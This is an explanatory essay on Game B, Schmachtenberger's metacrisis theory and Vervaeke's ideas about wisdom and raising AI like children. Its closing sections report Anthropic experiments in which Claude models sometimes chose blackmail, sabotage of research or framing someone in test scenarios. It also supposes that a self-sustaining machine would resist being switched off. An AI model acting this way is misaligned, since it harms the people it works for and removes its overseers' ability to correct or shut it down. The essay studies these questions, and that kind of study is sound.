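Jim Rutt and Bret Weinstein told the story of Game B in interviews that Rebel Wisdom recorded in 2019. In 2013 Rutt brought together thinkers from several fields to design a new "operating system for society", which the group came to call Game B. The project stalled after the group had met in person for about a year, but it survived as an online meeting place. Rebel Wisdom had meant to use the interviews in a longer film with more of the original members. In July 2020 it released them unfinished, with an apology to the people it had left out.

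Jordan Hall provided much of the channel's argument that society needed replacing. In the documentary *Deep Code*, released in July 2019, he argued that the structures of civilization were breaking down faster and faster and that people would have to evolve to survive. Two weeks later he and Vervaeke discussed the work of Joseph Tainter, an anthropologist who argued that societies solve problems by becoming more complex, until the burden of added complexity outweighs its benefits and they collapse. Fuller interviewed Hall again when Covid arrived in March 2020, and Rebel Wisdom introduced him as someone who had spent years predicting a crisis followed by a shift to a new system, though no such shift followed the pandemic.

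In December 2021 Hall spoke frankly about Web3, whose success mattered a great deal to him. Its supporters had thought that better software might solve the old problem of getting people to cooperate, but by then this seemed to be failing.

The case for Game B relies on the idea that civilizations like the present one destroy themselves. Schmachtenberger's evidence includes Easter Island, the Maya and Mesopotamia, where he thinks people ruined the land or waters they lived on. Scholars dispute how well Easter Island fits. In several of the usual examples of collapse, such as the Ottoman Empire, one state or dynasty replaced another while most of the population carried on. A defender can answer that earlier collapses were local and that the world economy now connects everyone, so no unaffected neighbour would be left to take over. This is a good reason to fear a global collapse more than a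 local one, but it does not make a global collapse any more likely.

The most common complaint about Game B is that it sets a goal without explaining how to reach it. The essay on the dangers of the cage and the chaos contains the same concession about the third attractor: "naming the basin is not the same as living there". The laboratory example shows why the goal is so hard to reach. Like the laboratory that slows down alone, a community that gives up win-lose competition while its neighbours continue gets 0. It would have to protect itself from competitors without becoming like them. Reformers also need working institutions to repair the broken ones.

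There was at least one attempt to turn these ideas into practical politics. In September 2020 Fuller asked Weinstein whether Unity 2020, Weinstein's plan for an alternative to Donald Trump and Joe Biden, was a Game B project and whether it could work. No Unity ticket stood in the election. A first failure proves little, but it is hard to say what would count as progress towards Game B, and unless its supporters know that, they cannot learn much from their failures.

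### AI as an accelerant

Schmachtenberger gave AI much more attention once ChatGPT had made it a public concern. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism*, Schmachtenberger and Hagens (2023) treat AI as a danger in its own right that also speeds up the whole metacrisis. This claim is theirs, not Fuller's, and comes from a conversation they recorded for Nate Hagens's podcast, which came out in May 2023, after Rebel Wisdom had closed.

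The "superorganism" of the title is the world economy. An ant colony can seem to have a purpose although no ant has planned anything, and on this view the economy likewise consumes energy and materials at a rate nobody has chosen. AI could help it consume more. A mining company might use AI to find ore, a fishing fleet to find fish, and a retailer to persuade people to buy things they had not thought of wanting, with each system doing what its owner asked.

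Most AI safety researchers work on a different problem, which is how to make an AI system do what people intend. If Schmachtenberger and Hagens are right, a perfectly obedient AI could still make the world worse by serving people with bad incentives. They also argue that, historically, clever groups have tended to defeat wiser ones that held back.

It is not obvious whether AI would raise or lower resource use overall. It could also help engineers design better batteries or waste less electricity. Hagens and Schmachtenberger can reply that savings make a product cheaper, so people buy more of it and may use up some or all of what was saved. That amount varies by product, and an argument about the economy as a whole cannot determine it.

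### One cure or several

Wilberg makes the best case for using these ideas in AI governance, the study of how companies, governments and international bodies should control AI. His slides for a talk, *Metacrisis and AI governance*, date both fields to about 2018, but people in each had paid little attention to the other. He finds that they agree on many points, including the danger of races between developers. He also accepts that metacrisis theory is little help with the details of policy and is mainly useful for deciding what to work on.

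Wilberg's most persuasive suggestion concerns the second attractor, tyranny. He thinks AI governance has concentrated on preventing breakdown by improving the incentives of companies and states. If tyranny is equally likely, he argues, researchers should give as much attention to the risk that somebody uses AI to seize power, and to ways AI might help large groups make decisions. But his examples, such as research on AI-enabled coups and the Cooperative AI Foundation, come from people who were already working on AI and did not need metacrisis theory to arrive at these ideas. Some who share his general outlook are also wary of relying on AI. In an online discussion of *Metacrisis and AI governance*, one participant preferred to begin with "humanistic practices" and give AI a supporting role at most.

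Wilberg also recommends Schmachtenberger's view that civilization itself is "misaligned" with human values. Schmachtenberger argues that longer lives have not brought a better quality of life, and that the usual accounts of progress leave out its side effects, including new risks. The point about side effects is fair, but the claim about quality of life is much harder to establish. The large fall in child deaths since the nineteenth century is strong evidence against any suggestion that progress has been an illusion.

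Effective altruists, who try to use evidence to find the best ways of doing good, have been more sceptical. One of their objections is that a single reform is unlikely to fix AI, climate change, pandemics and nuclear weapons, because it would have to work in four very different fields. Remedies that work extremely well are also often narrow, such as a vaccine, which can prevent a disease without reforming the health service.

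Suppose the world faces five deadly threats and has a separate remedy for each, with a 90 per cent chance of working. If the chances are independent, all five remedies work only 59 per cent of the time. With twenty threats, the figure is 12 per cent. This is the strongest argument for looking for a common cause, because a civilization that keeps producing new dangers will eventually fail to stop one. But a shared remedy is better only if its chance of working is higher than the chance that every separate remedy works, and nobody has described one clearly enough to make an estimate. People can also test separate remedies one at a time and keep the ones that work, which matters a great deal when some of the threats would be terrible without being fatal to everyone.

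Other specific remedies besides the Montreal Protocol have worked. States have limited the spread of nuclear weapons and banned chemical ones while remaining rivals in almost everything else. These measures have not been perfect, and a defender of Schmachtenberger could say that AI is harder to inspect than a warhead and more profitable than nerve gas.

The other objection is that cultures usually change over generations, while many effective altruists expect AI to become extremely powerful within years. They compare the metacrisis theorists to a doctor who recommends a better diet to a patient having a heart attack. Defenders answer that the forecasts may be wrong, that the internet has already made culture change faster, and that AI itself might help. The first answer is a good reason for some people to work on slow reforms. The other two need more care, because the *War on Sensemaking*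 films had blamed the same fast-moving technology for making people worse at thinking together.

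## The conversations with John Vervaeke on meaning, wisdom and machines

Schmachtenberger wanted to change the rules under which companies and states compete. Vervaeke would first change the competitors, because he thinks the abilities that make people intelligent also lead them to fool themselves. He appeared on Rebel Wisdom for more than three years, usually to talk about meaning, religion or conspiracy theories. His main public statements on AI came after the channel closed.

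### From Peterson's colleague to a film of his own

Vervaeke first appeared in April 2019, in the film *Jordan Peterson & the Meaning Crisis*. He taught in the same university department as Peterson, and also taught tai chi and mindfulness. He had begun a YouTube lecture series, *Awakening from the Meaning Crisis*.

Rebel Wisdom helped Vervaeke find people to talk to. In *The Religion That Is Not a Religion*, by Vervaeke and Jordan Hall, Vervaeke recalled that the two had first spoken on the channel. In one of their two films from 2019, they compared Hall's idea of "simulated thinking" with Vervaeke's work on "bullshit", talk that holds people's attention whether or not it is true. In May 2020 Fuller asked Vervaeke, the researcher Carl Miller and the philosopher Jules Evans why conspiracy theories inspire such certainty.

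That August, Vervaeke and Peter Limberg discussed reviving "dialogos", the kind of conversation they associated with early Greek philosophy, in which people try to reach an insight that none of them had at the start. Vervaeke practised something like it with Jonathan Pageau, an icon carver who interprets religious symbols, and the two took members' questions on Christianity and gnosticism in November 2020. In April 2022, Vervaeke talked to Jonathan Rowson, a philosopher and chess grandmaster, about dialogos and the existence of God.

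Rebel Wisdom announced a documentary about Vervaeke in November 2021 and asked animators and producers to help. It was meant to give newcomers a way into his work, which includes a lecture series of 50 episodes. The following June, after filming in Toronto, Rebel Wisdom still described the documentary as "forthcoming". Two conversations with Pageau from Toronto came out, but the documentary never reached the podcast feed, which ended that September. The feed left out some of the channel's YouTube films, so the documentary could have been released there, but there is no sign that it was.

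### Why intelligence is not enough

One chapter of Rebel Wisdom's January 2022 film on the pandemic is titled "What makes us intelligent leads to self-deception". This is Vervaeke's central claim, and *Meaning at Risk in the Age of Automated Information Processing*, an essay he wrote two years later, sets out the reasoning.

Vervaeke starts from the fact that anyone faces far more information than they can process. A person walking into a room could attend to thousands of details, recall thousands of memories and do thousands of things next. Checking whether each one matters would take far too long, so an intelligent creature has to ignore nearly all of them without checking. He calls the ability to do this while still picking out what matters *relevance realization*.

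He doesn't think rules can explain it. Being kind to a child is different from being kind to a student or a stranger, so the rule "be kind" needs more rules about how to apply it, and those need rules of their own. Eventually someone has to judge the situation without a rule. This is a good argument against programming a mind by hand, but a weaker one against language models, which learn from vast numbers of examples how a word's meaning changes with context.

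Anyone who decides that one thing matters also decides that other things don't, and can be wrong about both. These mistakes are hard to catch because the person is ignoring the evidence that would reveal them.

Suppose a couple who live in a dark flat go to see a house on a sunny afternoon. They notice the light in the kitchen and the size of the garden, but not the age of the boiler, the road behind the hedge or a faint smell in the hall. They couldn't have weighed every fact about the house, so it was sensible to ignore most of them. But now they want the house, and this changes what they notice next. They come to see the smell as part of the charm of an old building. One of them, who is good with numbers, makes a spreadsheet to show that they can afford it.

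Building the spreadsheet took intelligence, and it made the mistake harder to see. They would have done better to go back on a wet Monday morning, bring a friend who disliked the place, or notice their own excitement and wait a week. A rule about smells would not be enough, because the next house will have a different fault.

For Vervaeke, wisdom is the trained ability to correct this kind of self-deception and to stay in touch with what matters. Information alone seldom provides it, just as knowing that smoking is harmful seldom makes people stop. He recommends an "ecology of practices", a set of exercises that offset one another's weaknesses, which people keep up in a community with a shared worldview. Religions used to provide such practices and communities. When he asks his students where they go for wisdom, most of them say nothing, though they hold up their phones when he asks where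 they go for information.

The argument shows that every limited mind will sometimes ignore the wrong things, but not that cleverer minds do so just as often. A chess master considers fewer bad moves than a beginner and misses fewer good ones, so greater intelligence could reduce some of these errors. Vervaeke's case is strongest where people have a motive to be wrong, as the couple did once they had fallen in love with the kitchen. A company that stands to make billions from an AI system has such a motive when it decides which test results to worry about.

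### The machine and the demons

Two Rebel Wisdom conversations from 2022 sound as if they are about AI. In *The War on Reality*, released in April, Paul Kingsnorth talked to Mary Harrington. Kingsnorth is a former environmental campaigner who had recently become a Christian, and Harrington is a writer who calls herself a "reactionary feminist" and doubts that more freedom and progress still help most women. They objected to the modern wish to escape the limits of nature. Kingsnorth compared the world they described to a version of *The Matrix* in which "Agent Smith is the good guy".

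Kingsnorth uses "the machine" to mean technological society as a whole, including its markets, bureaucracies and habit of treating every limit as a problem to solve. Harrington's "luxury Gnosticism" is a related complaint. Many ancient Gnostics considered the material world a prison for the spirit, and she sees a similar contempt for the body among people rich enough to live mostly through screens.

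Vervaeke and Pageau took up that conversation in *Demons & the Machine*, released on 2 August. They asked whether modern people had replaced virtue with value, and whether "demons" might be patterns that exist independently of any one person. A stock-market panic illustrates what this could mean. Each seller has his own reasons and nobody is in charge, yet the panic carries on and draws more people in. That October, a chapter title in *Awakening to the Meaning Crisis*, Vervaeke's conversation with the writer Robert Wright, linked demons to "the conundrum of collective intelligence". Such a collective intelligence is much closer to the economy as Schmachtenberger and Hagens would describe it than to a computer program.

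Unlike "the machine", an AI system is a particular product that a company has trained and that other people can test or switch off. Someone could agree with all of Kingsnorth's complaints without knowing whether a chatbot will deceive its users. Proof that the chatbot was honest and safe would not reassure Kingsnorth, since people would then hand more of their lives over to it. Neither film's description mentions AI, and it would be a mistake to count the films as early warnings about it.

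### Vervaeke on AI after Rebel Wisdom

Vervaeke addressed AI directly in a video essay of almost two hours in spring 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. *AI* (Vervaeke, 2023) covered the science, philosophy and spiritual significance of the new systems. Vervaeke called the moment a *kairos*, a Greek word for a time when people must act, and thought it might be the greatest in history. He feared that pornographers and armies would be the first to give AI bodies.

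"Don't try and code into them rules and values," Vervaeke said of the machines, according to notes on the first half-hour in New Savanna (2023), a blog on culture and cognition. He wanted people to ask what it would be for the machines "to flourish for themselves". With the editor Shawn Coyne, he turned the essay into a series of short books, *Mentoring the Machines*, which compares developers to parents.

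He explained why in a podcast interview, Into the Impossible's *Mentoring the Machines*. Programmed values are safe only while the system does not reorganize itself in ways its makers didn't foresee, and he doubts anyone can guarantee that it won't. He would rather have a machine that cared about what is true and good, but he thinks nothing can care in that way unless it first has to look after itself. The machine would need some kind of body and would have to be *autopoietic*, or self-making, like a living cell that keeps rebuilding its own parts. Then it would have real needs, and information would matter to it.

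Vervaeke does not think this is bound to happen. He dismissed the forecasts of both "zoomers" and "doomers" as silly and preferred to speak of thresholds, points where people choose whether to go on. One such threshold is giving AI bodies. This is a useful reminder that engineers build these systems on purpose. But a government deciding how soon to pass a law needs at least a rough estimate of when a threshold will arrive.

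In March 2024 he and Pageau returned to the subject with the philosopher D. C. Schindler, this time discussing AI systems themselves. In *The Ontology of Artificial Intelligence*, Pageau (2024) presented the discussion as a response to the video essay.

In his lecture of 30 May 2025, *What AI Can Never Be*, Vervaeke asked whether AI could become wise. He granted that language models such as ChatGPT show a form of general intelligence, but said that they lack bodies, caring and what he calls participatory knowing. A schoolteacher, for example, knows *that* the lesson starts at nine (propositional knowing) and *how* to explain fractions (procedural knowing). She can see from where she stands which child is lost (perspectival knowing), and she knows the classroom by belonging to it as the teacher (participatory knowing). The lecture's title is stronger than its argument, which concerns the present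 kind of AI and does not rule out the embodied machines he had described in 2023.

He also said that people who want wise machines must first become wiser themselves, which in practice means doing the exercises and joining the communities he had recommended on Rebel Wisdom. Schmachtenberger takes this side of the problem seriously. In September 2023 he met in Oxford with Vervaeke and Iain McGilchrist, a psychiatrist who blames modern troubles on a narrow, "left-brain" way of seeing. Their conversation was published as *The Psychological Drivers of the Metacrisis* (McGilchrist, Vervaeke and Schmachtenberger, 2023). Wisdom alone would not get two laboratories out of a race, but it might help their directors trust each other once something else had made racing less profitable.

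### Bringing up a machine

The comparison with children has an obvious weakness. A child is born able to feel affection and shame, and for years its parents are stronger than it is. A machine with needs of its own might have no such feelings and might not be weaker than its makers, and it would have a reason to resist being switched off. Having needs is clearly not enough to make something care about truth, since a wasp has needs. Vervaeke admits that there are "no guarantees" with children either, but a bad upbringing usually produces one difficult adult, while a company can run thousands of copies of the same AI model.

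Recent experiments at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, are relevant to the separate question of whether a body is necessary. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) placed Claude in fictional situations where it could reach its goal by blackmail, by sabotaging research or by framing somebody for a crime. One older model misbehaved 22 per cent of the time. After training on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations, it still misbehaved 15 per cent of the time. When the examples also included good ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. The experiments did not test Vervaeke's theory, and linking them to it is an interpretation that neither he nor Anthropic has put forward.

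The researchers then tried training on conversations in which a human user had the dilemma and Claude gave careful advice. These conversations were much less like the test, but they worked as well as the best of the direct training with about one twenty-eighth of the text. The model trained on them also did best on a broader check of its behaviour. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why) and stories about admirable AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent.

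Vervaeke could take some encouragement from the finding that examples of the right action did little by themselves, while teaching the reasons for it did much more. But these models had no bodies or needs, and they learned from text, which Vervaeke associates with the propositional knowing he thinks modern culture overrates. If text alone can make good behaviour carry over to new situations, a body matters less for safety than he supposes.

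It is less clear how far this carries over. Kutasov and colleagues warn that a model may memorize the constitution without internalizing it. They also found that Claude behaved worse when the AI in the story had a different name, a change that would not affect an honest person's behavior. Anthropic had trained one released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, directly on scenarios like those in the test. It almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Vervaeke would expect such narrow learning from a system that does not care, but training on too narrow a range of examples could also explain it. Nobody has raised an embodied, self-making machine to see whether it does better.

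It is also hard to know what would count as success. The New Savanna notes criticize "too much talk" of autopoiesis and emergence, which their author regards as names for things nobody understands. The same could be said of wisdom. Anthropic can count how often a model resorts to blackmail, but there is no agreed way to count how often a person or a machine is wise. Questionnaires are a poor way to measure wisdom because people who are good at deceiving themselves will rate themselves highly.

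Some parts of Vervaeke's definition are easier to test than others. Researchers could record how often people spot their own mistakes before someone else does, and whether those who have meditated or practised dialogos for a year do it more often than those who haven't. They could put similar questions to an AI system. Being connected to reality is much harder to measure. Without a measure of it, a laboratory that took the advice to become wiser before building wise machines couldn't tell when it was wise enough to start.
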